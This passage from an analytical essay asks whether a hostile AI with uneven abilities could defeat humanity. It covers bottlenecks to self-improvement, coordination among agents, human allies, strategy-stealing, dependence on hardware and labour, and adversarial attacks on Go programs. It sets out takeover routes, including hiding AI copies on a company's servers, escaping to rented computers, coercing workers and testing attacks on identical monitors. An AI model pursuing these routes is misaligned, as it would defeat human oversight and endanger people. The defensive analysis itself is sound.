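How long a gap in an AI's abilities lasts depends on what the training requires. A company can improve its model's social skills with feedback from millions of users, but an AI in hiding gets no such feedback unless it contacts people. Research is also expensive. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, one researcher would spend about $8.4 million a year. An AI working on that scale would have to earn or steal the money and hide what it was buying.

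The AI would also face a problem that people know well: a new AI system may not share its maker's aims. An AI better at making systems capable than at making them obedient could create a rival. It might avoid this by changing itself in small steps or building only narrow tools, but both would probably take longer.

### The bottleneck argument

Even an AI with plenty of money and computers might find that one slow step held up everything else. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, shows how much this matters. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, give it as

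S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If AI speeds up 90% of a process without limit, p/s falls to zero and S is 1/0.1, or 10. A project that used to take 100 days still takes 10, because AI doesn't speed up the other 10% of the work.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
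|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

An AI that already does 90% of the work 100 times faster gains almost nothing from doing that 90% even faster. If it learns to do 99% of the work at that speed, the overall speedup rises from about 9 times to about 50 times.

This law, which people sometimes cite as a reason not to worry about AI improving itself, is reassuring only if some part of AI research resists automation for a long time. The limit on the speedup rises whenever AI learns to do part of the remaining work. Even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of research into one.

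An AI with uneven abilities might have trouble judging which research to pursue, as current models still do. It would then need better judgement to speed up the research meant to improve its judgement. It could still make progress, but at closer to the human pace. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

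The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on it, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is a poor guide to whether AI research is closing the gaps in judgement.

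If AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimates, it has made Anthropic's research about 1.8 times as fast. That speed-up could come from AI doing 60% of the work four times as fast, in which case the other 40% would limit the total speed-up to 2.5 times, by Amdahl's law. It could also come from AI doing 90% of the work twice as fast, and the limit would then be ten times. We therefore can't work out from the current speed-up alone how far the acceleration could go.

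METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. However, a bottleneck is hard to see early on. If AI does 90% of the work twice as fast, the other 10% takes up only 18% of the total time, but that share rises to 69% if AI does its part 20 times as fast.

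Google's experience looks different. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, which is much less than a system improving itself alone. Even so, the two statements are hard to reconcile unless the help became important very recently. The safety report is the better evidence because it assessed the whole research process.

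### Combining AI systems with different strengths

An AI that lacks a skill could work with a system that has it. In the simplest case, the other system is a tool. A general chatbot that plays chess badly can run a chess program and copy its moves, as long as it has the program and recognizes that it should use it. This works well for jobs that already have a tool, but nobody has built one for governing a city.

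A group of AI systems could be copies of one system or a mixture of specialists. *Superintelligence 5* notes that digital minds could be duplicated at will, that the duplicates could have closely matching goals, and that some kinds could share memories. But if one copy is bad at repairing machines, they all are. Specialists can cover each other's weaknesses, but they are less likely to share an aim. Training several specialists from a single model might provide some of both advantages.

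Specialists also have to use each other's skills well, and language models have been surprisingly bad at this. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of models did between 6.3% and 41.1% worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and bigger teams did worse. If one system in a group of five scores 9 at hacking and the others score 1, deferring to the expert gives the group a 9, while averaging gives it 2.6. The same habit made teams harder to mislead with hostile input, so people who corrupted one member of such a group might do less damage than they hoped.

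*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) pairs models on tasks that each could do alone, so any drop in performance must come from working together. Pairs sometimes fail because one model doesn't ask the other for facts it lacks. This would be a serious fault in a group of specialists, whose advantage is that each knows things the others don't.

Dividing up the work can also save less time than expected. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five copies of a model coding projects with 20 parts each. When 18 of the parts were independent, the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law was 1.8 times with two agents and 3.6 times with five, and the typical speed-up was about 2.2 times. When 16 of the parts depended on one another, extra agents hardly helped. The researchers had assigned the parts in advance. When agents had to divide the work themselves, they interfered with each other's work and spent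 time on messages.

Mieczkowski and colleagues also compare teams with and without a central coordinator. A coordinator reduces messages and conflicts between agents, but one slow agent can hold up the whole team. Without a coordinator, agents can pick up each other's work, but they have to communicate more. In a conflict, people could try to find and disable a team's coordinator, or intercept the extra messages if the team doesn't have one.

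These experiments used models from early 2026 or before, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Companies now use large teams of agents on real projects and lose money when the agents coordinate badly, so they have good reason to fix these faults. Fixing them would also make it easier for hostile AI systems to work together.

Nobody knows how much a very large group could achieve. A member of Bostrom's reading group estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. On that estimate, adding scientists had not increased the number of major discoveries. The member blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't read or even notice most of what their colleagues find. Others thought earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one who had worked on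 graphene said each experiment had to be much harder than the last.

The estimate is weak, since lists of great discoveries tend to stay about the same length however much science people do. But the disagreement matters for AI. If poor organisation is the main limit, a million AI systems that shared what they learned might do far better than a million scientists. But they would face the same difficulty as people if the easy discoveries have run out.

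### Getting people to do it

People can supply almost any skill an AI lacks, and an AI can hire many of them online without meeting them. But each recruit makes exposure more likely. The AI must also judge whether recruits have done the work properly, which is hard if it hired them because it was bad at it. A company in this position can rely on references, inspectors and the courts. An AI could pay a second person to check the first, but that person might also become suspicious.

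Human helpers also work at human speed. If people had to do a tenth of the work, an attack that would take a human organisation 100 days would still take at least 10, which might be long enough for somebody to notice.

An AI can use threats instead of payment to get some jobs done. Threats work best when it needs one simple act, such as a technician unlocking a door or approving a request. They are a poor way to get skilled work over several years, because a frightened worker may do as little as possible, sabotage the equipment or go to the police as soon as that seems safer than obeying.

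A willing ally could be much more useful. Someone who wanted power might supply the strategy and judgement that an AI lacked, while the AI did the technical work. Stuxnet, a computer worm, sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme with no strategic judgement of its own. People supplied that, along with years of planning and detailed intelligence about the target. With an ally like this, an AI could become dangerous well before it could plan a campaign alone.

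A partnership between an AI and a human ally would have weaknesses. They would have to communicate, which would leave evidence that investigators could find, and one person could direct only so many AI systems at a time. The ally would also have different aims from the AI. If the ally stayed in charge, the result would be a human dictator with a powerful AI, which would be terrible for everyone else but wouldn't be a victory for the AI.

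### When people have AI too

A hostile AI would probably face people who had AI systems of their own, so being better than unaided humans wouldn't be enough to win.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has given the strongest version of this argument, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that in games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and follow it. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

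Christiano assumes that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the future, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. If a hostile AI starts with 1% of the world's resources, the people with the other 99% can be treated as 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, the AI should end up with about 1% of the total on average. This could mean a small share for certain, or a 1% chance of taking everything.

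The argument requires people to have AI systems that are about as capable as the hostile one and that do what people want. With such systems, people would have the same strengths as the hostile AI and far more resources, so its strengths would give it little advantage. Its weaknesses would matter more, because people could fill gaps that it couldn't.

### Where strategy-stealing fails

Strategy-stealing depends on symmetry, which a real conflict might lack. An AI that only wanted to destroy could release a pathogen, and people would gain nothing by releasing one of their own. People would also have to protect the food, clean air and working hospitals they need while they fought. Christiano's answer for the worst case, as one critic summarises it, is that friendly AI could keep people safe as digital copies of their minds until the fighting stopped, but nobody has the technology to do this.

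People's AI systems might also share the attacker's weaknesses. If three AI monitors each miss one attack in ten, and they miss attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the monitors are copies of the same model, they may all miss the same attacks, letting one in ten through. A hostile copy of that model could test an attack on itself before using it. People can reduce this danger by using systems from several developers, although these may have learned from similar data in similar ways.

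Shared flaws could affect the systems' loyalty as well as their skill. Thousands of loyal copies of a model could oppose a single hostile copy with the same abilities. But if a fault in training turned all the copies hostile together, people would lose most of their AI defences just as the attack began. Many arguments that a rogue AI would be outnumbered rest on the assumption that only one goes rogue.

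Even loyal AI systems would be slower than hostile ones if people had to approve their actions. If an AI takes one minute to plan a move and a person takes ten minutes to approve it, the defenders make one move in the time a hostile AI makes eleven. Letting the loyal AI act without approval would remove the delay, but people would then be handing control to one AI to stop another from taking it. They could limit how much control they hand over by approving some responses in advance, such as cutting off a machine that behaves strangely, and making hard-to-reverse decisions themselves.

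A related objection is that people can't steal a strategy they don't understand. An AI that always deferred to its users would repeat their mistakes, and a hostile AI could exploit those mistakes. Christiano replies that the AI he has in mind would gather money, security and other flexible resources without waiting for detailed instructions, and its users would decide how to use them. That would help, but people would have to trust the AI with plans they couldn't fully check.

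People might also switch off the AI systems they need. One participant has described a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of how advanced AI might develop. The players included well-known AI researchers and former government officials. When the AI openly turned against people, the players agreed to unplug AI servers around the world, which took a few months in the game to do properly. By then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had turned off every system that might have competed with it. Afterwards, most of them agreed that the AI would probably find a way to win.

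That result was the players' opinion, and they were imagining a superintelligence. An AI with serious gaps might not manage to rebuild its position from a few computers, especially if it needed people's help and everyone was looking for it. The exercise is better evidence about the defenders. They had a clear warning and an unusual degree of international agreement, but they acted too slowly to catch the AI and gave up their best means of finding it. To avoid this, people would have to decide before an emergency which AI systems they trusted enough to leave running, and keep those systems on machines that other AI systems couldn't reach.

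## Dependence on hardware, energy and physical labour

Every AI system runs on chips, and people supply the electricity, cooling and repairs that keep the chips working. Many people conclude that humans would win a conflict, because they could switch an AI off, and an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply. For the same reason, RAND's list of what an AI would need to cause human extinction includes the ability to operate without human support. How much protection this reliance gives people depends on how long the hardware would last without them and how many of them an AI would need.

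### How long the power would last

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* gives one of the few detailed estimates of how long power stations would run if their staff disappeared. SDStaff Una, an engineer with months of experience in control rooms, wrote it for a reader in the early 2000s. The figures are informed guesses. The table compares them with how long the same plants might run if enough staff stayed but no more fuel arrived.

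| Power station | Nobody on site | Staffed, but with no new fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or six months at reduced output |
| Gas | 1–3 days | Until the pipeline loses pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days to weeks | Until an essential part wears out |

An AI that controlled a plant's software could do much of the control-room work, such as responding to the critical alarms that occur every one to three hours at a coal plant. The AI's electricity supply might then last closer to the times in the right-hand column, though a person or machine would still have to push coal onto the conveyor. Even nuclear plants need new fuel every 18 to 24 months, and *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) notes that refuelling takes hundreds of specialised workers.

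The grid that connects the plants is more fragile than most of them. In August 2003, a fairly minor series of faults shut down more than 265 North American power plants within a few hours, even though operators were trying to contain the damage. Una guesses that if nobody were working, most of the US and Canada would lose power within a day.

Data centres have batteries and generators for power failures, but National Geographic reports that most backup generators would stop within a day or two without refuelling and maintenance. According to Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026), the densest AI systems can reach a critical temperature within seconds of a serious cooling failure. Schneider sells cooling equipment, but the Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data centres on reliability, also warns that liquid cooling can shorten the time servers can run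 on batteries.

AI computing also wears out the equipment that powers it. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, explains that hundreds of thousands of chips can start and stop work together during training, so a large site's power demand can jump or collapse within seconds. Turbines have cracked under the strain, and operators have had to replace some batteries within weeks. One person who helps finance such sites said some were running only about 80% of the time. An AI could reduce the strain by running existing models instead of training new ones, but then it could not improve itself through training.

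### Repairs and new chips

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 AI chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight chips to a server, that is about nine interruptions a day, 78% of them caused by hardware. The job still spent at least 95% of its time on useful work, because software can isolate a faulty machine and continue the job on others. But somebody eventually has to repair the faulty machine. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a computing cluster where repair times depended mainly on when outside technicians could service the chips.

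*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware failed at a rate of 2–5% a month and often needed repair by the manufacturer. If an AI's servers failed at that rate and nobody fixed them, half would be out of action after 14 to 34 months. The chips last about five to seven years, according to the research group AI Impacts. So an AI with a secure electricity supply could probably run for a year or two on its existing hardware, and longer if it had robots that could move parts between machines.

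Making new chips is much harder. Cotra lists some of the steps an AI would have to take over: mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits into them with lithography machines, and constructing buildings and power stations for the finished chips. Only a few companies can do each step, and much of what their engineers know isn't written down.

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on the workers' unwritten knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects future systems to be good at learning by trial and error. However, an AI with only a year or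 two of working hardware left would have to learn very quickly unless it had practised first.

### How many people an AI would need

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. Nobody has done a proper count, and she wants researchers to map the whole production chain and track how the number shrinks. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that the US alone would need about 27 million workers on site (range 14 to 48 million) to keep society functioning in a severe pandemic. That figure includes farm and health workers, but an AI that relied on human technicians would also need people to feed and care for them.

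Cotra points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the people today would cut output to zero in every major sector of the economy. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first produce something on their own, however slowly. Past that point, an AI could survive on fairly low production by running on fewer servers. Suppose it could make only 1,000 servers a month. If 2% of its servers failed each month, the total would settle at 50,000, where losses equal production. At 5%, it would settle at 20,000.

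Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to sustain themselves without people within ten years, and might be able to within five. Lee, who disagrees with Cotra mainly about robots, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years.

### Robots in late 2026

Humanoid robots could, in principle, use tools and buildings designed for people. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by the founder of LinkerBot, a robotics company, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year but only a few thousand were working. Buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the field, sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and earned $174,362.

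Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly, although shipment counts disagree. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at over 22,000. The Chinese industry's own count, reported by Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, is over 40,000 for China alone. If the true total for 2026 is around 60,000 and output doubles annually, manufacturers will have built more than ten million by the end of 2033. If the robots worked well, that would be a workforce on the scale Cotra has in mind.

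Cotra suspects that software is the main thing holding robots back. If so, a better model could quickly make many existing robots useful, much as deep learning suddenly improved computer vision. Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate, because they lack the sensitive touch of human hands and break down too often. If each robot needed a repair once a week, a million of them would need about 143,000 repairs a day.

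Lee also expects companies to keep pairing specialised machines with people, because having a person carry parts to a fixed robot is cheaper than building a robot that can walk. Machines might then do 99% of the physical work while people remained essential. The last 1% would be scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles worldwide, so an AI couldn't gather a small group of workers to do it.

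### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of machines operating in public on a large scale. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

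On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's self-driving cars from freeways. State officials had found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after the cars repeatedly drove into construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo says nobody was hurt. After the ban, it stopped freeway rides in all five US areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

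A self-driving car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still mishandle situations that most drivers would find easy, such as closed roads and police controls. Both would be common in a war, so a fleet of these cars might be least reliable when an AI that had taken it over most needed it. The cars also share software, so a weakness that people discovered in one would probably exist in all of them.

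A hostile AI wouldn't obey a regulator, and it might accept far more crashes than Waymo can. That would make self-driving vehicles more useful as weapons but no more useful for carrying supplies, because a lorry that crashes doesn't deliver its spare parts.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems without bodies could defeat humanity even if none was cleverer than a person. The argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* begins with the number of copies. It assumes that the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing power used for training could then run the finished system for

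10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 317 million years. Divided among copies, that is enough to run more than 300 million of them for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

Karnofsky chose these figures for a system built around 2036, and training runs so far have been much smaller. A run of 10²⁷ calculations, closer to the scale of recent ones, would give about 317,000 copies if each still needed 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

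Under the same assumptions, a modern AI chip, which can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, could run ten copies at best. Each chip uses about a kilowatt, including cooling, so Karnofsky's 317 million copies would need about 32 million chips and 32 gigawatts of power. That is almost as much as the 33 gigawatts of working US data centres that the country's grid reliability body has assessed, according to Malik. Nobody could hide a population that size, but each copy would use only about 100 watts, roughly as much as a human body, so a 10-megawatt site that looked like any other small data centre could run 100,000 of them.

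Karnofsky describes several ways a population of AI systems could gain physical power. The systems could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property, creating an "AI headquarters" that would officially belong to people. They could falsify a company's view of its own servers so that the AI copies running there seemed to be working for the company. They could take over drones or robots, make a deal with a government, or have factories build robots with hidden controls. Once a headquarters had enough weapons or allies, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

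Karnofsky thinks that even if people allowed only a few AI systems to run, one that escaped could copy itself onto rented computers and grow from there. He compares AI to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could reach Earth only through the internet, and he thinks we should fear such a population too.

AISafety.info has a good reply to the claim that an AI can't do anything without a body. It gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without needing to be human. An AI also wouldn't have to make its own chips to grow, any more than a bank does. It could buy them, and suppliers would have no reason to refuse a paying customer.

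The reply is weaker once the conflict is in the open, because suppliers could then stop selling and people could cut off the electricity. The headquarters would have to rely on the supplies it had stored. It might last for years if it had a hydroelectric dam and plenty of spare servers, but less than a day if it relied on the public grid. Karnofsky suggests that a large AI population would find some way to protect itself from shutdown, but he offers his scenarios as examples and doesn't claim to show that any of them would work.

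Karnofsky also assumes that each copy can do any job a person could do from a computer. But copies of an uneven system all have the same weaknesses. If the system were poor at judging people, a hundred thousand copies would have trouble running a secret organisation of human allies, however well they wrote software.

### What dependence prevents and what it allows

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would not survive, because it would need people to run its supply chain. It could learn to run the whole supply chain first, but it would have to test its skills in the real world, and people would notice an AI making chips and running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice its hostile aims. A reader objected that this argument misses obvious ways to reduce these problems because it doesn't try to solve them from the AI's point of view.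 The objection is fair, since an AI company might happily pay for its own system to automate a chip factory, and nobody would see this as a warning.

Dependence on human labour gives an AI a reason to keep people alive only if its goals require it to keep running. An AI with a short-term goal might attack even if its servers would fail a week after the people who ran them died. An AI might also attack because it overestimated its own abilities. For example, one that had learned chip-making from textbooks might wrongly predict that it could run a factory, and discover the error only after the people with the necessary experience were dead. In both cases, humans would lose the conflict even though the AI would not survive for long.

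Dependence on human workers would give an AI reason to protect only the people it needed. If it needed 50 million workers, that would be about 0.6% of the world's population. In practice, though, it would have trouble killing everyone else without losing those workers too. Mulhall and colleagues warn that power companies could run out of control-room staff within a few weeks of a severe outbreak, because one infection can put a whole shift into quarantine. An AI that released a pathogen would need to protect its chosen workers beforehand, which would be hard to do without attracting attention.

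AI systems that still need human labour could coerce people, because coercion leaves them alive to do the work. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry them out. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he doubts that people would put up with it.

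Workers' willingness to cooperate would matter most while the AI needed tens of millions of them, because a general strike could destroy it. If automation reduced that number to a few thousand, the AI could guard, bribe or threaten them individually. People might therefore lose most of their protection well before AI could do without them, so Cotra wants to track how many workers AI still needs.

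### What it would cost to switch computers off

People also depend on computers, so they would hurt themselves by shutting down an AI's hardware. The damage would depend mostly on how much hardware they had to shut down.

Turning off only the large AI data centres would be expensive but bearable. Malik reports estimates of lost revenue from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute for each site. At $100,000 a minute, closing 100 sites for a month would cost about $430 billion, or less than half a percent of the world's annual output. The cost would grow as companies handed more work to AI and lost the staff who used to do it.

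Suddenly shutting down data centres could also damage the power grid. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* describes how lights flickered from Washington, D.C., to Chicago when a single data centre disconnected itself. Operators would need time to turn off dozens of sites safely, and a hostile AI could use that time to move.

If the AI had already spread to ordinary computers, people might have to turn those off as well. The closest precedent was in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. If losses rose in proportion, a similar failure of every Windows machine would have cost those companies more than $540 billion. The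 real figure would be higher, because in 2024 people used the other 99% of machines to keep services running and repair the damage.

Money is a poor measure of the harm from a longer shutdown. National Geographic reports that San Diego's sewage pumps backed up in less than 12 hours during a blackout in southern California. Mulhall and colleagues cite estimates that yields of major crops would fall by 15–37% in the year after a collapse of industry, and that losing industry for a year could cause famine even in the US. Shutting down computers would not necessarily cause industry to collapse, since people ran farms and power stations before they had computers. But they no longer have the equipment or staff to work that way, and would have to build the equipment and train the staff during the shutdown.

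A threat to switch everything off is believable only if people think that losing to the AI would be worse than the shutdown. They might not think so early in a conflict, when the evidence is unclear. They could make the threat less damaging to carry out by keeping water, food and power systems able to run without outside networks, and by practising shutting down AI data centres while leaving everything else running.

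## How a weaker opponent exploits a stronger one's blind spots

Shutting down computers is an expensive way to beat an AI. It might be cheaper to find a kind of situation it handles badly and keep putting it in that situation. People have already done this in the board game Go, where they exploit a flaw to beat programs far better than any human.

### The attack on KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills all of them captures the group.

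*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes an attack on David Wu's KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches possible continuations. At 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches, KataGo has an estimated rating of about 5,100. The highest rating any human had reached by 2024 was 3,877. A player rated that far below KataGo would be expected to win less than one game in a thousand.

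KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversarial policy, a way of playing that exploits one opponent's errors and needn't work against anyone else. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its defeats. The program couldn't see inside KataGo's network, but it could check how the network would respond to any position and use those responses to plan ahead. It began by playing at random and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

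The first attacker they trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo didn't search, and took only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own training. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another attacker, which discovered what they call the cyclic attack:

1. The attacker makes a small group of stones in an area that KataGo controls.
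2. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring and starts to fill its liberties.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere instead of saving the ring, and the attacker captures all of it.

KataGo usually loses the game after losing so many stones at once. For most of the game, it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. The table shows how often the attacker won when it used 600 visits per move.

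| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker would have taken roughly six years on one of the chips the researchers used, which is about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

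### Why KataGo missed the danger

Wu suggested an explanation in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the attack. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. An easy way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. In a ring, the total can keep going round and include the same liberties several times, so the ring looks much safer than it is. Wu found that KataGo usually judged these positions correctly after he edited them to break the ring. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so KataGo had little to gain from learning to count them properly.

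The first half of this explanation now looks doubtful. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it had the same weakness. In one position that black was winning, the program estimated white's chance of winning at 79.9%, but changing one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. The more likely cause is that programs rarely encounter such rings when they play against themselves. War with humanity would be even rarer in an AI's training, so the AI might well make mistakes that nobody had noticed in its ordinary work.

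### People using the attack without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and used its method without computer help. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. Pelrine lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the program had enough points elsewhere. Pelrine also won a game after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A top human player with that head start would almost never lose.

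The computer attacker did much worse when it faced programs it hadn't trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it planned as if they would move like KataGo. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, and others have used the same method to beat several more programs. A person who understands why an attack works can adapt it to a new opponent, which would help against an AI that had changed since anyone last examined it.

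One reader of the blog post objected that people hadn't really beaten KataGo, since a computer had found the strategy for them. The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers too, and a win is still a win. That seems right about the result, but the computer's role would matter in a conflict. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this flaw. So people can't count on discovering an AI's worst weaknesses just by using it, and may need a deliberate search with a lot of computing power.

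### Why the attacker lost to a novice

Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice at Go, played two games against the cyclic attacker and won them by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats novices, but a novice beat the attacker. This pattern is called non-transitivity, and it also occurs in rock, paper, scissors.

The formula that combined a side's abilities into a single strength, M, can't predict every winner when results are non-transitive, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the side with the higher M always won, A's M would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. No choice of weights or of the exponent p can fix this, because the result depends on who is playing whom.

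Ratings have the same limitation. Based only on its results against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the attacker would be rated around 5,700, about 620 points above KataGo, but it played worse than a novice. It was at a disadvantage in its two games against Tony Wang because it planned as though he would move like KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of its opponent would have changed the results.

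Exploiting one opponent often makes you vulnerable to others. Suppose your opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. If you always play paper, you win half the rounds and lose a quarter, but anyone who notices can beat you every time with scissors. If you instead choose among the three at random with equal chances, which game theorists call an equilibrium strategy, nobody can beat you on average, but you gain nothing from an opponent's bad habits. A strategy's exploitability is how much more the best counter-strategy can win against it than against an equilibrium strategy.

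KataGo's results show that a program can become far better than any human at Go while remaining very exploitable, even though, in theory, some forms of self-play eventually lead to an equilibrium strategy.

A stronger player can occasionally lose without having a blind spot, though. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for a kind of chess in which players can't see most of their opponent's pieces. Obscuro aims for equilibrium play, which sometimes means taking a calculated risk, so even a very weak player has some chance of beating it with a particular series of opening moves. People looking for an AI's flaws would therefore need a way to beat it repeatedly.

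### Three attempts to fix the flaw

Go ought to be an easy place to make an AI robust. Its rules are simple, attackers can only make legal moves, and the programs are already much better than people. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Training on examples.** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions that contained rings.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
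- **A different network.** They trained the vision transformer from scratch, and it reached the level of top professionals.

New attackers beat all three. The table shows the strongest attack on each. The middle column compares the total computing that went into the attacker with the total that went into the program it attacked.

| Defence | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
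|---|---|---|
| Training on examples (May 2024 version) | 9% | 56% |
| Repeated attack and defence | 26% | 42% |
| Different network | 467% | 78% |

Against the program that had been through nine rounds, the attacker won 90% of games when the program searched less. Its win rate fell to 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, so the defence had some effect. The attack on the vision transformer was the least efficient, because the researchers started from an existing attacker that had already used far more computing than the vision transformer. The extra training took about three-quarters as much computing as training the vision transformer.

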